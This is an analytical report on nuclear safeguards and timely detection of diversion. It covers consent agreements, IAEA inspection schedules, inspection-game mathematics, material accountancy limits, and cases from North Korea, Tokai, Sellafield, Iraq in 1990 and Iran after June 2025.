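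The administration had meanwhile begun to grant consent decades in advance. Agreements with Sweden and Norway in 1984 allowed 30 years of reprocessing in Britain and France, both nuclear-weapon states, but did not give advance consent for the plutonium's return. An agreement with Japan, sent to Congress in late 1987, covered reprocessing in Japan itself, including at plants not yet built. Weiss and the GAO both concluded that the Japanese agreement did not meet the standard. The GAO pointed out in a second report that nobody could be confident that warning would remain timely for 30 years while technology, safeguards and political relations changed. The Senate nevertheless rejected a resolution of disapproval by 53 to 30.

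By 1996 another agreement, with the European Atomic Energy Community, omitted the American consent rights altogether. Greenberg thought this practice had departed from the law's original meaning but that courts would now defer to it. The commercial reason for long-term consent is that utilities need to plan fuel supplies years ahead. But a standard that depends on days or weeks of warning requires current information, and a 30-year approval relies on a forecast.

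### Safeguarding and monitoring

Victor Gilinsky, a former US nuclear regulator, and Henry Sokolski asked the IAEA to apply a similar test to its own work. In *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?*, a paper for an agency symposium in October 2014, they recommended that the agency separate what it can safeguard from what it can only monitor. In their terms, safeguarding means detecting a possible diversion early enough for outside authorities to intervene before the state builds a bomb, while monitoring means learning of the diversion afterwards. They argued that the IAEA can only monitor reprocessing and enrichment plants, because a country that runs them is "within arm's reach of nuclear weapons".

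Gilinsky and Sokolski saw no technical remedy. Centrifuge plants are much easier to switch to highly enriched uranium than the older gaseous-diffusion plants, and a 2006 US Department of Energy document conceded that no technology could prevent a state from diverting these plants to weapons use. Gilinsky and Sokolski still wanted the IAEA to inspect the plants, but to stop implying that inspections there would give timely detection.

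The argument is strongest for reprocessing, because separated plutonium can be converted to weapons use so quickly. The House committee had reached much the same judgement in 1977. Enrichment plants vary more, because the time a plant needs to produce a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium depends on the number and efficiency of its centrifuges and on how much uranium the state has already partly enriched. A large plant with a large stock of this uranium might do it within weeks, while a small plant with little stock might need a year. Whether inspectors can safeguard a plant in Gilinsky and Sokolski's sense therefore depends partly on limits that governments can negotiate.

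Whether a warning is timely depends partly on the response. Two weeks is too little for a Security Council that needs months to agree on sanctions, but it might be enough for a government with a military plan ready. Monitoring can also deter violations even when it detects them too late to stop them, since a state that expects severe penalties may decide not to start. This deterrence requires governments to carry out the penalties, and Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, saw no consensus on how to treat violators.

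### North Korea, 1992–2006

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have concluded a safeguards agreement within 18 months, but took more than six years. It declared its nuclear material on 4 May 1992, and inspectors arrived three weeks later. When IAEA staff analysed the declared plutonium, they found that its irradiation date did not match the declaration. North Korea had carried out at least one earlier, unreported round of reprocessing.

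The difference between the plutonium North Korea declared and the plutonium inspectors first found was only 60 grams, less than 1 per cent of a significant quantity. This was below the IAEA's technical threshold of 100 grams for a discrepancy, and safeguards staff debated whether to tell the director general, Hans Blix. Heinonen, then an inspector, thought they should, because he suspected more undeclared material and North Korea had been evasive from the start. The staff did inform Blix. If they had applied the threshold mechanically, they would have lost the warning.

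The IAEA then spent months seeking an explanation. Blix asked for "visits", a softer word than "inspections", to two suspected waste sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. In February 1993 the Board saw American satellite images of a trench running from a laboratory there to an underground waste tank, and called on North Korea to give inspectors access. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April, about ten months after the first inspection, the Board found the country in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. Blix reported the case to the Security Council five days later. The Council issued a statement of concern, and on 11 May it passed a resolution that only "called upon" North Korea to comply, because China opposed a demand.

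In June 1994 North Korea unloaded large amounts of fuel from its reactor in a way that obstructed verification. The Board suspended most technical assistance, and North Korea left the IAEA three days later. Under the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States reached later that year, North Korea froze its main plants at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The IAEA monitored the freeze, but the original discrepancy remained unresolved. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had acknowledged an enrichment programme. North Korea asked the inspectors to leave that December and, by its own account, withdrew from the NPT in January 2003. The Board reported the case to the Council again, but the Council could not agree on a response. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and the Council adopted a sanctions resolution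 five days later.

Governments had more than 14 years between the first discrepancy and the test, far longer than any timeliness goal would give them, but they could not agree on a response that both stopped the programme and lasted. The case looks like a success only if it is judged by warning time alone. Even the warning was late in one respect, because North Korea had already separated some plutonium before any inspector arrived. The freeze held back plutonium production at Yongbyon for about eight years, a substantial result, but it depended on North Korea's continued consent.

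Response time therefore cannot be estimated the way conversion time can. An engineer can estimate how long it takes to cast and machine plutonium, but nobody can calculate when, or whether, China and the United States will agree on sanctions. Pressure can also make the next violation harder to detect. North Korea announced its departure from the NPT after the demand for special inspections, and left the IAEA after losing assistance. Iran stopped applying its additional protocol when the Board voted to report it in 2006. Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, had feared that Iran would follow North Korea out of the treaty if governments pressed it too hard.

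### A year's breakout time

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran and six world powers concluded in July 2015, gave governments more time to respond by slowing Iran's path to a bomb. Its negotiators used the idea of breakout time, the time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon with its existing stock and centrifuges. The Obama administration estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and aimed to extend it to at least a year. Iran agreed to enrich uranium with no more than about 5,000 centrifuges and to limit its stockpile to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to at most 3.67 per cent, so an attempt to produce weapon-grade uranium would take longer. American officials argued that a year would be enough to notice such an attempt and respond with sanctions or, if necessary, force.

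Breakout time, unlike the IAEA's conversion time, ends when the state has enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, usually as a gas. The state would still have to convert the uranium into metal parts and assemble the weapon, which makes the one-year figure cautious. But the estimate covers only known plants and stocks, so a hidden centrifuge plant could make the real time shorter than the estimate.

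A year of breakout time would have helped little under ordinary inspections. The IAEA's timeliness goal for low-enriched uranium is also one year, so inspectors could have met the goal and still found the diversion just as Iran finished enriching. The deal therefore included much closer inspection, which Findlay described as providing unparalleled access and information.

The negotiators also prepared part of the response in advance. If a participant complained to the Security Council of a serious breach, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. This avoided the disagreements that had taken up most of the more than four years between the first public allegation in 2002 and sanctions in 2006. At that pace, a year would have been far too short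 for a response.

Restored sanctions would still have needed time to affect Iran's economy, and they might not have changed its plans. Findlay warned that if Iran cooperated only grudgingly and kept testing the limits, even the best IAEA reporting would not prevent a crisis. The one-year margin also lasted only while Iran kept to the deal's limits. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran built up its uranium stock and enriched to higher levels, and the estimated breakout time fell to weeks.

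## Inspection schedules and the chance of detection

Governments can act before a weapon is finished only if inspectors find the diversion early enough. A timeliness goal sets how often inspectors look for a loss, but even monthly inspections give no warning if they all miss it. The detection probability is the chance that an inspection reveals a diversion that has already happened. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) reported in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that the IAEA's advisory group recommended a detection probability of at least 90 to 95 per cent, with false alarms less than 5 per cent of the time.

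Detecting a diversion takes a lot of work even in a store of countable items. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the state has swapped four of them for dummies. An inspector who measures 20 cans at random has a 60 per cent chance of picking at least one dummy, and needs to measure 52 cans for a 95 per cent chance. The state could instead take the same 8 kg by removing 80 grams from every can. Measuring any can could then reveal the diversion, but only with an instrument precise enough to detect a 4 per cent shortfall.

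### Fixed and random dates

If a state commits a violation just after a scheduled visit, the detection lag is the whole interval between visits, or longer if the next inspection misses the violation. With monthly visits and a detection probability of one half, the average lag is two months, and the state has a one in eight chance of going undetected through three visits.

Inspectors can also come unannounced. Sanborn and Lu, in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, traced this idea to the early 1980s, when the IAEA had more and more plants to cover on a fixed inspection budget. Suppose that inspectors arrive at random, at an average rate of r visits a day, and that each visit finds the diversion with probability p. Divide the time T after the diversion into n short slices. The chance of a successful inspection in any one slice is about rpT/n, so the chance that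 every slice passes without one is (1 − rpT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get thinner, this approaches exp(−rpT). The chance of detection within T is therefore:

P = 1 − exp(−rpT)

The table gives the results for T = 10 days, the upper end of the IAEA's estimate for turning plutonium metal into bomb parts.

| Average time between visits | Chance of detection if p = 1 | Chance of detection if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
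| 30 days | 28% | 15% |
| 10 days | 63% | 39% |
| 3.3 days | 95% | 78% |
| 1.7 days | Over 99% | 95% |

A visit every 3.3 days comes to about 110 a year for each plant. That is more than twice as many as weekly visits, which would already have exceeded the IAEA's worldwide total.

Fixed visits every ten days would take only 37 inspections a year at each plant and, if none failed, would reveal every diversion within ten days. Random visits make sense when the budget is too small for that. With perfect inspections and an average of one random visit a month, the state can expect 30 days before discovery, the same as under a fixed monthly schedule. But it can't count on having 30 days, and it runs a 28 per cent risk of discovery within the first ten.

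The formula assumes that a visit today has no effect on the chance of another tomorrow. If inspectors made exactly one surprise visit each calendar month and came on the 3rd, the state would know that no other visit was coming that month. The formula also assumes that each inspection's chance of success doesn't depend on earlier results. A dummy that fools one inspector will probably fool the next one with the same instrument, so repeated visits may raise the chance of detection by less than the table shows.

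### What game theory adds

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is keeping a rule that they could gain by breaking. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, described a simple version in which both sides choose once, without seeing the other's choice. Neither can settle on a fixed choice, because the inspected side will comply if the inspector is certain to come, which wastes the visit, and cheat if the inspector is certain to stay away. The solution is for both to choose at random, with particular odds.

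The inspector's odds follow from making cheating no better than compliance. If undetected cheating brings a gain l, detection brings a fine f and an inspection catches a violation with probability p, the inspector has to come with probability q:

q = l / (p(l + f))

If the fine is four times the gain, an inspector who catches every violation needs to inspect 20 per cent of the time, and one who misses half of them needs to inspect 40 per cent of the time. If there is no fine, even constant inspection can't make cheating unprofitable. In nuclear safeguards, the fine is whatever other governments do after learning of a diversion. A state that expects the Security Council to take 13 years to impose sanctions, as it did with North Korea, may treat the fine as close to zero.

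Real inspections are spread over time, and the state can see when inspectors visit. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) credited the mathematician Melvin Dresher with what was probably the first published inspection game, in 1962, which he suggested using to verify a ban on nuclear tests. In the game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the other side may cheat in at most one period. The inspector catches the violation only by inspecting in that period.

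In a model with three months and one inspection, the state scores +1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for compliance. The inspector should come in the first month with a probability of 25 per cent. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to one third in the second month and to certainty in the third. The overall probabilities for the three months are 25, 25 and 50 per cent. The inspector is more likely to wait until the last month because the state can cheat safely once the only inspection has taken place. The state still gains 0.5 on average.

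Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gave the general solution. With n periods and m inspections, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n, the state's expected gain in Dresher's game is:

V = C(n−1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

Over 12 months, the state's expected gain is 0.55 with three inspections and 0.18 with six. The gain is above zero whenever there are fewer inspections than periods, because the state can wait and hope that the inspector runs out of visits. Von Stengel also considered an inspector who commits in advance to the same random schedule, so that the state knows the odds of a visit but not the dates. The state then complies as long as any inspections remain. An agency that wants to deter diversion therefore has a reason to announce how likely its visits are and to keep some in reserve.

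Von Stengel extended the game to several violations, such as a series of thefts that together supply enough material for a bomb. Under his assumptions, the inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on whether earlier thefts succeeded, so inspectors can follow it even though they don't know about the thefts they missed.

Dresher's inspector has to catch the cheat in the act. A later inspection can still reveal missing plutonium, however, so a state that has diverted some wants to delay detection as long as possible. In *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, Rothenstein and Zamir (2002) studied a game in which the cheat's payoff is the time from violation to detection, using the example of a plant that pollutes a river. They built on work by Diamond, who assumed that inspections never fail. In their game, the inspector makes one secret visit during a period, and a perfect inspection at the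 end reveals any violation still hidden.

In Diamond's version, the inspector should choose a random date in the first 63 per cent of the period, with later dates more likely than early ones. The cheat should start at once with a probability of 37 per cent and otherwise wait for a random moment. The average lag before detection is then 1/e, or 37 per cent, of the period. For a one-year period that is 4.4 months, compared with six if the cheat knows the visit will take place at mid-year. Rothenstein and Zamir extended the model to include inspection errors. By their formula, if the inspector raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and misses 5 per cent of violations, the average lag rises to 4.7 months. A false alarm helps the cheat because it reveals that the visit is over.

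A random inspection date improves on a fixed one only if the operator can't tell when the inspection happens. If he sees the inspector arrive, he can start a violation on the first day, which is detected at the visit, or wait until the inspector has left, which delays detection until the end of the year. The two delays add up to a year, so whatever dates the inspector chooses, one of these plans gives the operator at least six months on average before detection. Avenhaus and Krieger associated unobserved inspections with instruments and remote surveillance, because an operator can't tell when somebody is looking at the data.

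*Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) also uses the time to detection as the payoff, but in a game played step by step. Avenhaus and Krieger later classified its model as one that allows false alarms, missed violations and any number of inspections, and in which both sides can revise their plans during the year.

Avenhaus and Krieger separated such games from "critical time" games, in which the inspector wins only by detecting the violation before a deadline. They traced both kinds to the IAEA's objective, which mentions "early" as well as "timely" detection, and took conversion time as the deadline. For plutonium metal, the deadline matters more than the average lag, because reducing that lag from 6 months to 4.4 is no help if the state needs only ten days to convert it. The average is more useful where damage builds up steadily, as with the polluted river. Avenhaus and Krieger also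 conceded that some inspection games treat idealised problems and have no practical application they knew of.

### Material unaccounted for and false alarms

In plants that process powders and liquids, the detection probability depends mainly on measurement. The material unaccounted for (MUF) at an honest plant varies around zero from one stocktaking to the next, so inspectors need a threshold above which they treat it as suspicious. A lower threshold lets them detect more diversions but makes them more likely to accuse honest operators.

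Let σ be the standard deviation of the MUF, and suppose that measurement errors follow the usual bell curve. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors have to set the threshold at 1.645σ. If the state has taken some material, the MUF varies around the amount taken instead of around zero. For it to exceed the threshold 95 per cent of the time, the amount taken has to be another 1.645σ above the threshold. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore:

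1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

At the plutonium plant described earlier, which handles 800 kg between stocktakings, σ is 8 kg. The alarm threshold is about 13 kg, and the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is about 26 kg, more than three significant quantities. If the state takes one significant quantity, 8 kg, the chance of an alarm is only 26 per cent. With a probability that low, the random-inspection formula requires more than one inspection a day for a 95 per cent chance of detection within ten days. Even inspections that frequent would not achieve this in practice, because the measurement errors would be largely the same each day.

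Cochran made the same point with a small plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The fuel contains about 1 per cent plutonium, or 800 kg. He put the usual accounting discrepancy at 0.5 to 1 per cent of that, or 4 to 8 kg a year, which is half to one significant quantity. At a plant ten times larger, the discrepancy would be 40 to 80 kg a year. Cochran concluded that a state could divert a significant quantity without detection in about a month at the large plant and in a year at the small one. This conclusion is slightly overstated, because even at the small plant an 8 kg loss has some chance of raising an alarm, but the state would probably escape detection.

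Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to process 800 tonnes a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cited a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that inspectors there could reliably detect only losses above 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. Taking 8 kg from such a plant would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6. Kuperman and colleagues quoted Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho. She estimated in 2009 that a 1 per cent uncertainty there meant 80 kg of plutonium, and concluded that the IAEA needed additional measures.

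Lyman thought the IAEA should accept more false alarms in return for a better chance of detection, as travellers had accepted stricter airport screening after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This could help at a small plant. At Rokkasho, however, a threshold low enough to give a 95 per cent chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would cause a false alarm in about 94 of every 100 years with no loss. Kuperman and colleagues noted that operators who face too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off. Only better measurement, or evidence from outside the accounts, could solve the problem at a plant of this size.

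For a time the IAEA judged large plants by an "accountancy verification goal", based on the 3.29σ formula and what measurements could detect, instead of by the significant quantity. Lyman found that the term was gone from the IAEA's criteria by 1991 and did not appear in its 2001 glossary. He noted that some people saw this as a return to a stricter standard, but thought it could also have hidden how poorly accountancy performed. Dropping the relaxed goal did not improve the measurements, and in 2022 the IAEA still expected the 1 per cent uncertainty that Miller had used in 1990.

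### Sixty-nine kilograms at Tokai

At a plant in Tokai, Japan, a discrepancy took a long time to explain even though nobody was accused of taking anything. The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, which made mixed-oxide fuel, started up in 1988. Its operator, PNC, soon noticed that plutonium powder was sticking to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle the material. PNC and experts from Los Alamos built an instrument to measure the residue without opening the equipment, but the measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15 per cent.

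By 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg, enough for eight bombs by the IAEA's reckoning. Even if all of it was powder in the gloveboxes, the uncertainty was about 10 kg, more than a significant quantity. According to Lyman, the IAEA could not rule out with 95 per cent confidence that at least 8 kg had gone missing. The agency wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, remove the powder and analyse it. PNC refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the discrepancy public that year. PNC then shut the plant and replaced the old gloveboxes at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

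The plant had been running for eight years by then, and more than two years had passed since the disclosure, although the timeliness goal for this material was one month. The remaining gap could still have been larger than a significant quantity. The case is good evidence about measurement and about how reluctant inspectors and operators are to stop a plant, but not of diversion. Kuperman and colleagues wrote that the IAEA had never accused Japan of blocking intrusive measures to divert material. Lyman, a critic of plutonium fuel, was an author of both accounts, so the two are not independent.

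Another Tokai plant, which had reprocessed spent fuel since 1977, had a larger discrepancy. In January 2003 Japan admitted that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than it should have received. A few months later Japan reduced the figure to 59 kg by attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the fuel's metal casings and 29 kg to radioactive decay. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste is among the hardest to measure.

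### Weekly accounts and a leak at Sellafield

Inspectors can reduce the uncertainty by closing the accounts more often. If Rokkasho handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about 154 kg would pass through it each week. A 1 per cent uncertainty on that amount is about 1.5 kg, so inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 5 kg. Miller calculated that weekly stocktakings would be enough to detect an abrupt diversion of one significant quantity at a large plant.

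But one full stocktaking at such a plant takes about a week. Near-real-time accountancy avoids the shutdown by using instruments to estimate the plutonium in tanks and pipes while the plant runs, but these estimates are much rougher. Kuperman and colleagues cited an uncertainty of 6 per cent for one such system at Rokkasho, which would be more than 9 kg on a week's plutonium. Weekly accounts are also worse at detecting protracted diversion. A state that took 160 grams a week would have a significant quantity within a year, while each week's loss would be about a tenth of even the 1.5 kg error.

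In 2001 BNFL, which operated the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain, and the European inspectorate, Euratom, described near-real-time accounting at the plant as "fully operational". An accident tested the method in 2004, when a pipe feeding one of the tanks used for accounting began to leak. BNFL's safeguards department gave the first warning in March 2005, eight months after the leak began, when it noticed that the accounts didn't match. Confirming the cause took another month. By the time BNFL found the leak, 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium had escaped.

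The accountants noticed the loss before the plant's safety instruments did, so the system was of some use. But the loss was large, at 190 kg or about 24 significant quantities, and nobody was trying to hide it. After the accident, BNFL said that its accounting system was never meant to track material in near real time. If that was true, the accident shows less about what weekly accounting could achieve than about how far a plant's practice can fall short of the official description.

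### A bomb's worth in hours

Centrifuge plants that make reactor fuel normally contain no material that a state could use directly in a weapon, but a state could use the same machines to make some. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016), a Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory report, estimates how quickly a state could do this at a plant large enough to fuel about 30 power reactors.

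Cochran pointed out that starting from reactor fuel saves most of the enrichment work. In an ideal calculation, making one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium from fuel enriched to 5 per cent takes 1.2 tonnes of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The plant can do 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year, or about 11 a day, so it could make nine significant quantities a day until its stock of 5 per cent uranium ran out. It could turn a month's production of reactor fuel into enough weapon-grade uranium for about 80 bombs in nine days.

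A real plant would be slower. The centrifuges are linked in groups called cascades, whose shape suits low enrichment. Goldston and colleagues assumed that the operator would leave the cascades intact and connect them in series, raising the uranium from 5 to 34 per cent and then to 94 per cent. This wastes much of the uranium, but a fully converted plant could still turn a month's stock into 13 significant quantities in three days. If the operator converted only one of the plant's eight units and kept the other seven making reactor fuel, it could produce 12 significant quantities a month for as long as natural uranium arrived. With ten days' stock to start from, it could produce 17.

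These figures leave out the time needed to change the pipes, and Goldston and colleagues called their scenarios only a qualitative guide. But they thought the state might change the pipes, restart the cascades and make its first significant quantity within days. The product would be a gas, and the IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn it into metal parts in one to three weeks. A state that began just after a monthly inspection could therefore finish before the next one. If monthly visits are the main source of warning, this supports Gilinsky and Sokolski's claim that the IAEA can only monitor such plants.

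### Instruments that call inspectors in

Goldston and colleagues thought instruments could provide much earlier warning. On-line enrichment monitors, which the IAEA was beginning to install in 2016, measure the enrichment of the gas in a plant's main pipes. Scales under the gas cylinders show how much uranium enters and leaves each unit, so the IAEA could compare the two almost continuously. But the operator shares control of the scales, so Goldston and colleagues wanted the IAEA to have its own flow meters under seal.

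An operator could get around all of this by telling the IAEA that a unit was shutting down for maintenance. The report therefore proposed sensors to detect the conversion work itself. Cutting into the pipes would release uranium gas, which reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride, and lasers can quickly detect hydrogen fluoride across a large hall. Other options were electronic seals on the points where an operator could connect new pipes, and cameras with software that reports changes without revealing the design. The pipe sensors would be less useful at Russian-designed plants because, as Miller explained in a passage Cochran quoted, operators there can change the enrichment level by switching valves from the control room.

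In the Princeton proposal, each instrument might send a simple status signal every six hours. If several independent signals looked wrong, inspectors could demand access to the centrifuge halls at two hours' notice. The detection lag could then fall from weeks to a day or so. This would require exceptionally reliable instruments. The example plant's 24 enrichment monitors alone would send about 35,000 signals a year. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would produce nearly five false alarms a day. Keeping false alarms to no more than one a year would require a rate of about one in 35,000.

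In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe surfaces in the plant and analyse the particles, which can reveal enrichment above the declared level. Miller thought this had greatly improved the IAEA's ability to detect secret production since 1995, because a plant can hardly avoid releasing some particles. But sampling can reveal the enrichment only after the plant has made the material and inspectors have collected and analysed the samples. It can deter a state that wants to enrich a little uranium in secret for years, but it offers less protection against one that plans to finish within weeks. It also can't detect additional low-enriched uranium that the state might send to a hidden plant.

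Short-notice random inspections would help at both kinds of plant. Johnson recommended them for large reprocessing plants, where inspectors could look for signs of diversion that don't depend on the MUF, but Kuperman and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the IAEA had not yet introduced such additional measures at Rokkasho. The specialists who designed the safeguards there considered "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, the state and the operator the most important factor in their success. A state that has decided to make a bomb would presumably withdraw that cooperation. It could cut the data link or turn inspectors away. Either step would itself be a warning, but the IAEA would no longer know what was happening inside.

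## Iraq in 1990 and Iran since 2025

In 1990 Iraq's government ordered the diversion of highly enriched uranium that IAEA inspectors were checking on a regular schedule. Inspectors have not seen Iran's far larger stock of such uranium since June 2025, and the IAEA can't tell whether Iran's government has diverted any of it.

### Iraq's reactor fuel

Iraq had bought highly enriched fuel from the Soviet Union and France for research reactors at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre south of Baghdad. It was also secretly building enrichment plants, but they had made almost no highly enriched uranium when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. In mid-August, the leadership ordered its engineers to extract the uranium from the safeguarded fuel, enrich part of it further and build a weapon within six months. Albright, who took part in the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, called this a crash programme in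 *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997).

An article published by the Middle East Policy Council, an American organisation, tallies the fuel. The last column is the weight multiplied by the enrichment.

| Fuel | Uranium | Enrichment | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, Soviet | Almost 14 kg | 50% | About 7 kg |
| Lightly irradiated, French | 11.9 kg | 93% | 11.1 kg |
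| Fresh, French | Almost 0.5 kg | 93% | Under 0.5 kg |

The total is about 18.5 kg of uranium-235, or three quarters of a significant quantity, and it is probably too low. The Soviet Union also exported research-reactor fuel enriched to 80 per cent, and if the Soviet fuel in the table was enriched to that level, the total would be about 23 kg. The table also omits irradiated Soviet fuel, although Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, listed both fresh and irradiated fuel for the Soviet-built reactor among the material that inspectors looked for after the war. If that fuel is included, Iraq may have had more than one significant quantity.

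Even so, the material would barely have been enough. An IAEA inspector told the article's author that Iraqi scientists were planning a solid core of about 18 kg of weapon-grade uranium. The 18.5 kg in the table would make at most 20 kg of uranium at 93 per cent, before any losses in extraction and machining. This helps explain why Iraq meant to use all its fuel and enrich some of it further. Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear official who later defected, said that the weapon designers also considered using the uranium without further enrichment.

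### A diversion timed to the inspections

Thorne, a former member of the IAEA's team in Iraq, wrote that inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year. The timeliness goal for a significant quantity of fresh highly enriched uranium was about a month, but Iraq's fresh fuel contained less than half a significant quantity, which may be why the IAEA came so rarely. The declared buildings covered little more than a quarter of the site. According to Hamza, officials spent days rehearsing answers to the inspectors' likely questions, then escorted them along fixed routes that avoided the secret laboratories. The government knew the agency's procedures well because an Iraqi physicist had worked as an IAEA inspector.

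The IAEA carried out a routine inspection of the fuel in November 1990. Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to divert all of it after that visit and have metal ready for the weapon by April 1991. On a twice-yearly schedule, the next inspection would have been due around May, so inspectors would have found the loss about a month after the metal was ready, and perhaps after the weapon was finished. Iraq's plan was the same as that of the hypothetical state that takes its plutonium the day after a visit.

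The two accounts give different dates, since six months from mid-August is mid-February, not April. The April date may already reflect a delay, or it may belong to a later version of the plan. The order and the removal were also separate steps, so engineers could prepare from August while the fuel stayed in place for the November inspectors to count.

### Why Iraq was late

The work was several months behind schedule when the American-led coalition began bombing in mid-January 1991. Albright judged that Iraq was unlikely to have finished a device before the summer or the end of that year, roughly 10 to 16 months after the order. US intelligence estimated at the time that a crude device would take six months to a year. The IAEA's conversion times for such fuel range from one week to three months.

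Iraq was so much slower because its facilities were not ready. Its main enrichment method was electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to bend beams of charged uranium atoms so that the lighter atoms follow a tighter curve. According to Albright's analysis of Iraqi progress reports, the three larger machines at Tuwaitha produced only about 360 grams of uranium in 1990, at an average enrichment of 7 per cent. The programme had only ever made 7.3 grams enriched above 20 per cent. At Tarmiya, the first production plant, 8 of 90 planned machines were in place, and in their best month they reached about 5 per cent of design output. Iraq did not expect to commission its centrifuge plant until 1994. Equipment in this state was unlikely to upgrade several kilograms of uranium within months.

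The IAEA's estimate assumes that the state has built and tested everything beforehand, so Iraq's slowness does not show that the estimate is wrong. Albright thought that Iraq, after extensive preparation, could finish a weapon within a few weeks of receiving enough highly enriched uranium. A government that skips the preparation may need a year.

The extra months would have helped other governments only if they had known about the plan. Most of the delay came before the removal, when inspectors would have found nothing missing. The coalition went to war over Kuwait without knowing the bomb programme's deadline, and its bombing stopped the work. Albright reported that Iraq may have resumed part of it after the war, until inspectors ended it in May 1991. But those inspectors had powers far beyond those of ordinary safeguards, under a Security Council resolution imposed on a defeated country.

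### Five years to learn of the order

In April 1991 Iraq denied having any weapon-usable material, then corrected itself nine days later. The first inspection team arrived in May and quickly located most of the safeguarded fuel. At the height of the bombing, Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated highly enriched fuel out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland. They readily showed the inspectors where it was and helped them verify it.

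The inspectors also uncovered a large secret enrichment programme that summer. But the order to use the safeguarded fuel stayed hidden until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents. Five years had passed since the order, and the IAEA had been inspecting Iraq with exceptional powers for more than four of them.

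An inventory shows where material is but gives little evidence of what a government means to do with it, so finding the fuel had not revealed Iraq's plan. Nuclear accountancy would have raised an alarm only after Iraq took the uranium, which it had planned to do just after the inspectors left.

### Iran's 440.9 kilograms

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the campaign, which lasted until 24 June. The IAEA stopped all its inspections in the country for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement. By its estimate, Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. In significant quantities, that is:

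440.9 kg × 0.60 = about 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

The 60 per cent figure is a ceiling, so the true total may be slightly lower. The material already counts as highly enriched, but a weapon designer would probably prefer 90 per cent, which would take little extra work. In an ideal calculation that leaves waste at 20 per cent, Iran would need about 49 kg of its stock and 0.06 tonnes of separative work for each significant quantity at 90 per cent. Starting from reactor fuel at 5 per cent would take twenty times as much work. About 150 centrifuges, each doing 5 kg of separative work a year, could produce one significant quantity from the 60 per cent stock in a month. The whole stock would yield about nine significant quantities this way.

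The IAEA's guidelines call for it to verify such material every month, as Reuters reported in *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). By mid-November 2026, inspectors had carried out none of the 17 monthly checks that had come due. The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026), its account of the IAEA's latest report, that inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost every day before the war. Citing Bloomberg, it added that the agency had also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of low-enriched uranium.

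If Iran had a hidden workshop ready and removed the uranium in June 2025, it could have finished bomb parts within weeks. If it was as badly prepared as Iraq in 1990, it might have needed 10 to 16 months. Verification has now lapsed for longer than either period, so inspectors would not have been at the uranium's last known locations during either a fast or a slow effort.

### Why a gap cannot be filled later

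The IAEA relies on seals and cameras for continuity of knowledge, which spares inspectors from measuring the same material at every visit. Once inspectors lose access to this equipment, they can rely on their last measurement only for the day they took it. They then have to measure the material again and explain any difference.

In Iran, inspectors would compare new measurements with an estimate for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. One significant quantity is about 42 kg of the 60 per cent uranium, less than a tenth of the stock. If inspectors found 400 kg, Iran could say, perhaps truthfully, that the strikes had destroyed the rest or buried it under rubble. Inspectors could dig, take samples and look for contamination, but they might not be able to tell whether the missing uranium had been lost in the bombing or removed.

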